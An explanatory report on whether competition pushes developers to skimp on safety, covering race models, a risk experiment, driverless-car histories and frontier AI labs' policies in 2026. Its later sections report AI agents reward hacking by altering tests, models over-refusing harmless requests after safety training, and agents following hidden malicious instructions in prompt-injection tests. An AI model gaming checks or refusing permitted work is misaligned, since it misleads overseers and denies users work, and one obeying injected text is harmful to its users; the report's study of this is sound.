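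Unsafe choices also earned more points in each round, but they put the winner's money at risk. A winner who had always played unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. Someone who had played unsafe half the time faced half that risk. Losers faced none. These are the average earnings of players who never change their strategy:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe player against a safe one | Safe player against an unsafe one |
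|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At a 10% risk, playing unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60%, the best reply is to match the rival. Against a safe rival, playing safe earns 59 and playing unsafe earns 48.6, while against an unsafe rival, playing unsafe earns 27.2 and playing safe earns 5.4. But players can switch between rounds. Someone who plays unsafe once and safe for the remaining eight rounds will finish half a step ahead of a rival who always plays safe. Even in the 90% group, doing this carries only a 10% risk.

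The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and neither came true. They expected people to be more careful at a 90% risk than at 60%, but both groups played unsafe 56% of the time. They also expected a gambling task to predict who would take more risks in the race, and it did not.

The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members played unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation. The groups were recruited at different times, and South Africans made up more than two thirds of the 10% group but less than a quarter of the 60% group. After the first round, the effect of the risk level was no longer statistically significant when adjusted for nationality and other differences.

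A rival's behaviour was a better predictor of whether a participant would play unsafe. The odds were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the rival had played unsafe, depending on the analysis. A participant who otherwise had a 50% chance of playing unsafe would then have a 65% to 70% chance. When the analysis allowed for some pairs being more reckless overall, the effect was smaller and just short of statistical significance. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment is needed to confirm it.

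The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker, and "drives" is too strong a word for it. In one analysis, being a step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but only if both players had just played safe. That result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048). It was not significant in a similar analysis that left out participants' first choices (*p* = 0.113), and in a simpler analysis the estimate had the opposite sign. Among participants who had just played unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to do it again. Players who like taking risks also tend to be ahead because they have taken them, so the effect of position is hard to isolate.

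Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted a model in which players copy successful strategies. When players copy reliably, the model predicts almost no unsafe play in the 90% group, far below the 56% observed in the experiment. The model fits the data best when players barely respond to success. The experiment therefore gives little support to the sharp thresholds in the theory. It also does not show that competition makes people reckless, because every participant had a competitor and there was no comparison group.

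### What if safety costs no speed?

Both worked examples give very different results if being careful does not slow anyone down. Suppose that safe and unsafe players in the experiment's game move at the same speed and earn the same in each round. Two players who never change their strategy then tie. A safe player earns 68 points against any opponent. An unsafe player earns 61.2, 27.2 or 6.8, depending on the risk, so there is no reason to play unsafe even in the 10% group.

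Now suppose that unsafe work is slower, perhaps because mistakes take time to fix, and moves a player only 0.8 steps. A safe player who meets an unsafe one wins the race and earns 120 points, while the unsafe player earns 16, so competition now rewards safety.

But in this game, a very small speed advantage for unsafe play is almost as bad for safety as a large one. If unsafe play is just 1% faster, it still wins every race against a player who is always safe, and it is the better choice against such a player at any risk below 42%, compared with about 51% at the original speed. The short race studied by Han and colleagues is similar. As the speed advantage shrinks towards nothing, the highest risk at which unsafe play spreads falls only to 67%, then drops to zero when the speeds are equal. Small advantages matter this much because the winner takes the whole prize, however narrow the victory.

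The result is more encouraging in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, because a less careful team can still lose to a more skilled one. Let a team's score be its skill minus *k* times its safety, so that *k* is the price of full safety. For the two hostile teams in the earlier example, the outcome is:

| Price of full safety (*k*) | Safety that each team chooses | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
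| 2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1 (the original example) | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 0.5 or less, including zero and below | 1 | 0% |

Halving the speed lost to safety is enough to remove the risk. With five teams, the loss would have to fall by four fifths. Reducing it therefore helps most when luck, skill or money can outweigh a small slowdown, and much less when the slightest lead decides the race.

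Earlier technologies do not show which value of *k* is realistic. Security work delayed Digital's VAX kernel, but Rust seems to save Android's programmers time. Only measurements of current AI models can show how much safety work slows their developers down. A company that wrongly believes safety will slow it down has the same reason to skimp on safety as one that is right. Developers also need to know how to make a system safe, even if doing so would not slow them down.

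### What the models cannot establish about real developers

None of these models estimates its main quantities from the behaviour of AI companies. Nobody has measured how hostile the companies are to one another, how much a month's lead is worth to them, or how likely their systems are to cause a disaster. The models can show which conditions would lead to a dangerous race, but not whether those conditions exist. Even the direction of some effects depends on how a model is set up. For example, the models disagree about the effect of the number of competitors.

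The models also tend to assume lock-in. In most of them, the first team to finish, or the one furthest ahead at the end, takes the prize, and the model ends there. But Golder and Tellis found that the first company to sell a product seldom stays in the lead. Advanced AI may be different, perhaps because a leading system could help build its successor, but models that assume a decisive prize cannot be evidence that one exists.

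The models and experiments also largely leave out repair. A disaster usually ends the game or wipes out a player's earnings. Developers can't learn from smaller accidents, as Microsoft did from the Code Red and Nimda worms, or update their systems after release. This fits a catastrophe from which nobody recovers, but for lesser harms it omits much of what made steam boilers and Windows safer.

Customers have very little influence in these models. In the model by Han and colleagues, an unsafe player loses some income if it is discovered. Otherwise, buyers do not ask for safety, insurers do not charge more for danger, and courts do not award damages. Each company also acts as one person with one aim, whereas in a real company engineers may refuse to release a system and directors may overrule them. The experiment does not fill these gaps, because its participants were strangers playing for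 a £2 prize, with no shareholders or reputation to protect.

Most of the race models also differ from the historical cases in that the careful team keeps up with its rivals by becoming less careful. Digital's secure kernel, by contrast, stayed secure and never reached the market. An AI company that started out cautious could therefore fit the theory despite an excellent market share, if it had weakened its safety rules to get there.

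## What happened in the race to build driverless cars?

Companies have raced to put driverless cars on public roads since the 2010s, so this AI race already has results. When the software fails it can kill a bystander, and investigators can usually trace the failure to one company. By late 2026 Waymo, the most cautious of the main American contenders, was well ahead. Uber and Cruise, which had hurried, had given up. Tesla had a cheaper design and was growing fast from a much smaller base.

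### The rival designs

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. These sensors have different weaknesses, so lidar can still detect a pedestrian when low sun dazzles a camera. The cars also use detailed maps, which Waymo must prepare before it opens in a new city. Waymo began offering driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020, but did not announce its first million miles without a human driver until February 2023. Over those miles, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough to report to the police.

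Tesla relies on cameras and on a neural network that learns from recorded driving. Cameras are cheap, and a car that needs no detailed map could in principle work in a new city immediately. Paxton (2026), in *Cybercab Scale-up*, sees some evidence for this approach, since Tesla's driver-assistance software already works in many countries. The design lacks the protection of a second kind of sensor, and whether that makes it unsafe has to be judged from its crash record.

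Uber and Cruise used lidar, radar and maps, as Waymo did. Their failures had more to do with how they ran their programmes than with cheap equipment.

### Uber and the death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

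1. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, about 350 feet away, while travelling at 45 mph. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist.
2. The software did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. When it changed its classification of an object, it also ignored where the object had been before. It therefore never predicted her path correctly.
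3. With 1.2 seconds left, it recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, and to rely on the human operator instead.
4. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause and that Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to the crash. The unit that ran the tests had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division. It had switched off Volvo's automatic braking during tests, partly because the two companies' radars interfered with each other. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

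Uber had saved time by skipping fairly cheap precautions. By September 2018 it had software that, in a simulation of the crash, started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the pedestrian. By December it had solved the radar problem and put the second person back in the car. But it had gone nine months without testing on public roads, and it resumed on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. It sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

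### How Cruise lost its permit

General Motors (GM) bought Cruise in 2016. According to Luu's notes on a law firm's investigation of Cruise, the company began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the city had asked California's utilities regulator to make driverless cars meet safety requirements before they could expand there. The regulator allowed unlimited expansion anyway.

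On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car then began to pull over instead of staying where it was, and dragged her about 20 feet, causing serious injuries.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. When Cruise briefed officials that day, it played a video but did not mention the dragging. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video properly. Safety and engineering staff asked about taking the cars off the road, but the chief executive and chief operating officer refused. Cruise's written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, also left out the dragging.

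California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information (California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise then stopped driving nationwide, recalled 950 vehicles and lost its chief executive. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). A month later GM stopped funding its robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition (ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle*).

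The law firm Cruise hired did not find that Cruise's staff had set out to deceive regulators, and it did not assess how safe the cars were. The accident was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than 5 million miles. The case is better evidence that hiding an accident harms a company than that Cruise's cars drove worse than Waymo's. GM might eventually have given up on Cruise even without the scandal. Cruise had operating losses of more than $10 billion from 2016 and less than $500 million in revenue, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*.

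### How safe are Waymo's cars?

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The last column below reflects chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but not uncertainty in the human rate.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
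|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The first range is wide because it is based on only about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo does best in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, with 15 injury crashes compared with an expected 404. It does least well in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with an expected 169. The figures count crashes regardless of fault, so they include those in which another driver rear-ended a Waymo.

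Waymo did this analysis itself. Waymo staff also wrote an earlier, peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues). The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot).

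Some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete, as Hawkins (2026) reports, and there are several reasons to be careful with the comparison.

- Police never hear about many human crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.
- The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study of insurance claims led by the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, made a separate comparison with newer cars and still found 90% fewer injury claims.
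- Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. An empty car has nobody inside to hurt. But airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and those crashes fell by just as much.
- The comparison leaves out freeways and crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. It also has too few miles for a separate comparison of deaths.

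These problems could change the size of the reduction, but together they are unlikely to account for all of it. How Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver in a new car is less certain. Its cars still make mistakes. In 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 of them because faulty software had caused collisions with chains and gates.

### Tesla's launch in Austin

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with about a dozen cars and a human observer in the front seat of each (Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA 'Investigates' Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025)). Videos soon showed cars braking suddenly and driving on the wrong side of the road, and NHTSA contacted the company. By January 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes, two of which caused minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin,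 Texas* (2026).

Electrek estimated that this was one crash every 57,000 miles, almost four times the rate Tesla gives for minor collisions by ordinary drivers (reprinted in SoylentNews' *Tesla 'Robotaxi' adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month*, 2026). That comparison is unreliable because Tesla had to report even a car backing into a pole at 1 mph. Injury crashes are a fairer measure. Tesla had two in about 800,000 miles, or 2.5 per million miles, which is between Waymo's rate of 0.52 in Austin and the human rate of 3.25. But with only two crashes, the 95% range runs from about 0.3 to 9, so we can't tell whether Tesla was safer or more dangerous than either. A human observer was also aboard and may have prevented other crashes.

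Tesla made its record harder to judge by asking regulators to withhold its descriptions of crashes. The descriptions became public in May 2026 and showed that remote operators had been driving during at least two of the crashes (Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* (2026)). Tesla has since removed the observers from many cars and introduced the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. According to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026), Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months of service, but that count is weak evidence about risk without the number of miles driven.

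### Who was ahead in late 2026?

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Cities served | 14 in September | 8 in November |
| Miles | 271.3 million driverless by June | More than 10 million "autonomous" by December |
| Vehicles on the Texas register, November | 1,321 | 1,556 |

The Waymo city count comes from Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026), and Tesla's comes from Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* (2026). Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not explain whether its 10 million miles included supervised driving. Waymo gave about 1.5 million rides in California alone in September 2026. Waymo's lead is less secure in Texas, where Tesla more than doubled its registered fleet between 9 October and 25 November, though a registered car is not necessarily carrying passengers. Earlier in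 the year, a Reuters reporter using Tesla's service in Dallas needed nearly two hours for a five-mile trip.

Tesla's main advantage is price. It is offering the Cybercab to selected private buyers for $29,990 plus $299 a month, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Waymo's cars carry more equipment and almost certainly cost more. If the difference is $70,000 and each car lasts 300,000 miles, half of them with a passenger, the extra cost is about 47 cents per passenger mile, or $2.33 on a five-mile ride. Many riders might pay that for a shorter wait, but the extra cost would hurt Waymo in a price war. Waymo could narrow the gap by driving fewer empty miles, and its newer vehicle, the Ojai, uses fewer cameras and lidars than its older Jaguars.

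Waymo could still lose its lead, since passengers can switch to another company by opening a different app. But if Tesla wins because cameras turn out to be safe enough, a cheaper design will have won without being unsafe. A Tesla win would support the argument about unsafe designs only if its cars hurt noticeably more people per mile than Waymo's.

### Why did the careful company do well?

In driverless taxis, the careful design also arrived first. Waymo was carrying the public without drivers about a year before Cruise and almost five years before Tesla. In driver assistance, though, Tesla led by selling its cheaper system to a very large number of car owners, who remain responsible for watching the road. The cheaper design spread fastest where it needed no driverless permit and a human driver could be blamed for crashes. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead,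 2026), published in a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 950 crashes in NHTSA's data for January to September 2026 in which Tesla's assistance system was involved and an airbag opened. The count does not show that the software caused them.

Permits mattered most after something had gone wrong. California let Cruise expand over San Francisco's objections, but once it decided to stop the company's driverless cars, it could do so within a day. Arizona had no process for checking safety plans before Uber's tests, and it suspended the tests eight days after the death in Tempe. Both states could act quickly because the harm was visible and nobody doubted whose car was involved. Even so, California's DMV learned about the dragging from another agency, not from Cruise.

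There is less evidence that liability made companies careful. Uber reportedly settled with the victim's family soon after the crash (FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*). Cruise's federal fine and a $112,500 penalty from the state utilities regulator (Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*) were tiny compared with its losses, and losing the right to operate cost it far more than those penalties did.

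Waymo also had a rich parent company that was willing to wait. Google, and later Alphabet, paid for about 14 years of work before the cars had driven their first million miles without a driver. GM was rich too, but it gave up after eight years. A start-up with the same design and patience would probably have run out of money long before it could show that its cars were safer. Waymo also started four years before Cruise and six years before Uber's programme, so some of its lead may come from experience rather than caution.

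## Have the more careful AI companies lost ground?

Anthropic has done more than any other frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) to build a reputation for caution. In November 2026 it had the top-ranked public model and completed the largest stock-market launch on record. But in February it had dropped its promise to stop work on a model if it could not make that model safe enough. Its success may mean that careful companies can win, or that they have to relax their rules to do so. Which is true depends largely on how much a developer has to give up for safety.

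### Three kinds of alignment tax

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divides the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. His figures come from OpenAI's early work on GPT-3, a language model released in 2020.

| Kind | What the developer gives up | Leike's example |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The model does worse at some tasks, or needs more computing to do as well | If a model has to try every task twice to match the original, the tax is 100% |
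| Development | Researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who rate answers | Roughly 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, by his guess |
| Delay | Time between finishing the basic model and having a version fit to release | About nine months for GPT-3, and about three for later models |

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had already drawn a similar distinction between performance, cost and date. Leike thought the performance tax mattered most to customers. Even a 10% tax might be too much, because a business can easily switch to another company's model. He worried less about development costs, since most of them do not depend on the size of the model. But the delay might grow again once models do work that people struggle to check and the old training methods are no longer enough.

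Leike's example of a performance tax is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched in 2022 with strict safeguards, which also blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney came out later with fewer safeguards, and more people used them. Leike warns that the products differed in other ways too. Stable Diffusion, for instance, was free to download. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, people discovered after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that it could generate child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but nobody could repair the copies people had already downloaded, which still circulate widely.

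OpenAI had a more encouraging result with InstructGPT, which it made from GPT-3 in three steps.

1. People wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. People compared different answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict which they would prefer.
3. OpenAI adjusted the first model until the second one rated its answers more highly.

InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation, though OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into InstructGPT's training. In ordinary use, people significantly preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For most customers, the extra training made the model more useful, because GPT-3 only continued whatever text it received,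 while InstructGPT was trained to follow instructions.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment could add to capability more generally. InstructGPT is good evidence for this where alignment means doing what the customer asks, but weaker evidence where it means refusing dangerous requests. Leike points out that the preference figures leave out the effect of content restrictions.

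### What safety training costs reasoning models

Reasoning models, which became common in 2025, work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when developers teach such a model to refuse harmful requests. It trained two versions of an open model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. One version learned from short, fixed refusals and the other from refusals with long reasoning. The study then measured accuracy on three sets of mathematics and science problems and counted harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

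| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After it learned to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After training on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals made the model very safe by this measure, but lowered its accuracy by more than learning to reason had raised it. The other two taxes were tiny, since the safety training took only ten to fifteen minutes on eight processors. The measure of harm was also broad. The harmful questions included a request for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word.

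Later research suggests that much of this loss was avoidable. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the same short refusals but limited how far training could change the model. A model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers, and ordinary training can alter every entry. LoRA leaves each table unchanged and adds a correction to it, the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, training therefore adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

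In three models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, this made the answers about as safe as full training did, and accuracy stayed close to its original level. Xue and Mirzasoleiman think it works because refusing harmful requests is a simple change that does not require rewriting the whole model. They did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its safety training.

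*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes much of the loss to the training examples themselves, which another model or a person wrote in a style unlike that of the model being trained. Rewriting the short refusals to suit the model improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with ordinary training. Huang and colleagues had seen a hint of this when they trained a DeepSeek model on reasoned refusals written by another DeepSeek model. The trained model lost only one percentage point on a science test, but its rate of harmful answers also fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

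At each step of training, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, calculated which change would make the model safer and which would make it reason better. If the two conflicted, they removed the part of the safety change that worked against reasoning. For example, if the best change for safety were three steps east and one step south, but reasoning improved to the north, they would take the three steps east and skip the step south.

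With this method, the average safety score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 44% to 93%. Its average score for mathematics, programming and general knowledge fell by 0.7 points, while that average rose slightly for a smaller and a larger model. A 671-billion-parameter model's score for general knowledge fell by 1.3 points.

However, safety training also made the model refuse more harmless requests, which those tests would not detect. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused about 5% of harmless requests that looked suspicious. After safety training it refused 48%, apparently in the same version that had kept its reasoning scores. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22%. Such refusals make a model less useful to customers, even if it is still excellent at mathematics.

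Another approach adds specially written texts about AI behaviour to a model's initial training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities, and expects developers to adopt safety methods more readily when they are cheap and easy to fit into existing training. Most of these experiments used fairly small open models, so they cannot show how much performance Anthropic or OpenAI gives up for safety. But they suggest that the performance loss depends heavily on the method and has been falling.

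### Which AI models cheat?

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent that has to repair a program might alter the test that checks the program instead of fixing the fault. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the rates below, which cover 25 scenarios.

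| Model | Developer | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Astra, one of the two strongest public models, cheated least, and Flash, from Google's cheaper range, cheated most. If good behaviour always made models less capable, the results should be closer to the reverse. Capability does not explain everything, since Opus 5.5 did as well as the more powerful Fable 5.2. The developers with the best models may have more money and staff to devote to preventing cheating.

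Gray Swan also tested agents by hiding malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Google, which had the worst model in another test, had the best two in this one. Attackers succeeded against two of its newer models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. They succeeded against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% of the time and against an Nvidia model 94.3% of the time, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

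Even at Astra's rate of 0.8% per opportunity, an agent has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At 4.1%, the chance is about 98%. Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents get opportunities to cheat many times a day (TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*).

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). In its cybersecurity tests, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

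A company's reputation is also a poor guide to how its models behave. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, helped with requests about terrorist attacks and biological weapons with little resistance. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for made-up answers (The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*).

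### What companies did under pressure

Anthropic gave up a head start in 2022 when it finished training an early version of Claude that summer but held it back for more safety testing, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and by one estimate 100 million people were using it two months later. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. The episode supports the claim that more careful developers reach the public later, and the race started despite Anthropic's delay. But the delay did not determine which company would have the strongest model four years later.

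In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to look for dangerous abilities in new models, compared with the months earlier testers had. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient. The same month it added a clause to its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, under which it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the decision, and to make sure that relaxing them did not meaningfully add to the danger. The clause still lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards, much as in Polborn's model.

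DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its v3.2 model in December 2025 without reporting any pre-release safety tests. Transformer acknowledged that the company may have run tests and kept the results private. The model was slightly behind the best American ones, so any time DeepSeek saved did not give it the lead. But anyone could download the model and remove its safeguards, and Transformer worried that American companies would use the release as an excuse to be less careful themselves.

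#### Anthropic's broken promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, listed abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. In May 2025, the company activated a new level of protection under the policy, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The same month, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, reasoning that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk.

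Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The next version, in 2024, let it do so whenever a rival reached, or was about to reach, one of the policy's danger levels without equivalent safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise altogether. Anthropic (2026) gave these reasons:

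- It often couldn't tell whether a model had become dangerous. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory trials took so much time that stronger models were available before they finished.
- Governments had done less than it hoped, and had begun to give competitiveness priority over safety.
- It might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. A report by the research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

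Anthropic eased its safety restrictions mainly because of competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if the company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that one-sided promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

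Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, unless it loses its lead in the meantime. If all its main competitors can already make such a case, it will wait until it can too. It makes no such promise when a less careful rival is close behind, which is when a company is most likely to feel tempted to skimp on safety.

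Anthropic dropped the promise because of a situation it feared, not because caution had already made it fall behind. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, and that it had introduced its existing safeguards at reasonable cost. The decision therefore shows how burdensome Anthropic expected stricter safeguards to be, but not whether it was right.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, including some models that it uses only internally. They also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they fear that other companies will copy the retreat without publishing similar reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, says in *Anthropic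 Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider the commitment broken.

#### Delays in autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. He said both companies cared more about beating each other than about safety (Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*).

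Both companies then slowed down, at least briefly. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). On 28 September it stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). OpenAI did not fall far behind, since GPT-6.2 Astra was among the strongest public models by December.

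On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would be half of a three-month gap.

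Anthropic's new policy did not require this delay, so the company is evidently still willing to give up some time for safety. It also had other reasons to appear careful. The Associated Press reported in September that both companies were preparing to sell shares and hoped to influence regulation. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though other news may have contributed.

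### Did Anthropic get ahead by relaxing its rules?

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second among public models in November 2026. On 19 November Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock-market launch, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

The day before, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, said in a public statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." More than 1,000 people have signed it, according to the center's *AISN #86*. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and some people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers accuse Anthropic of weakening its commitments, lobbying for regulation that suits it, and doing more than any other company to speed up AI that improves itself. Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude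 helps to build the next (Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*).

Amodei had answered similar criticism in October with a list of choices that lost Anthropic money or influence. The list, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes delaying a model called Mythos, blocking many biology requests, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and clashing with the US Department of War. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices had these effects, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them.

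Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin, whose own list included $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the loss of the promise to pause. Calvin also quoted a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place".

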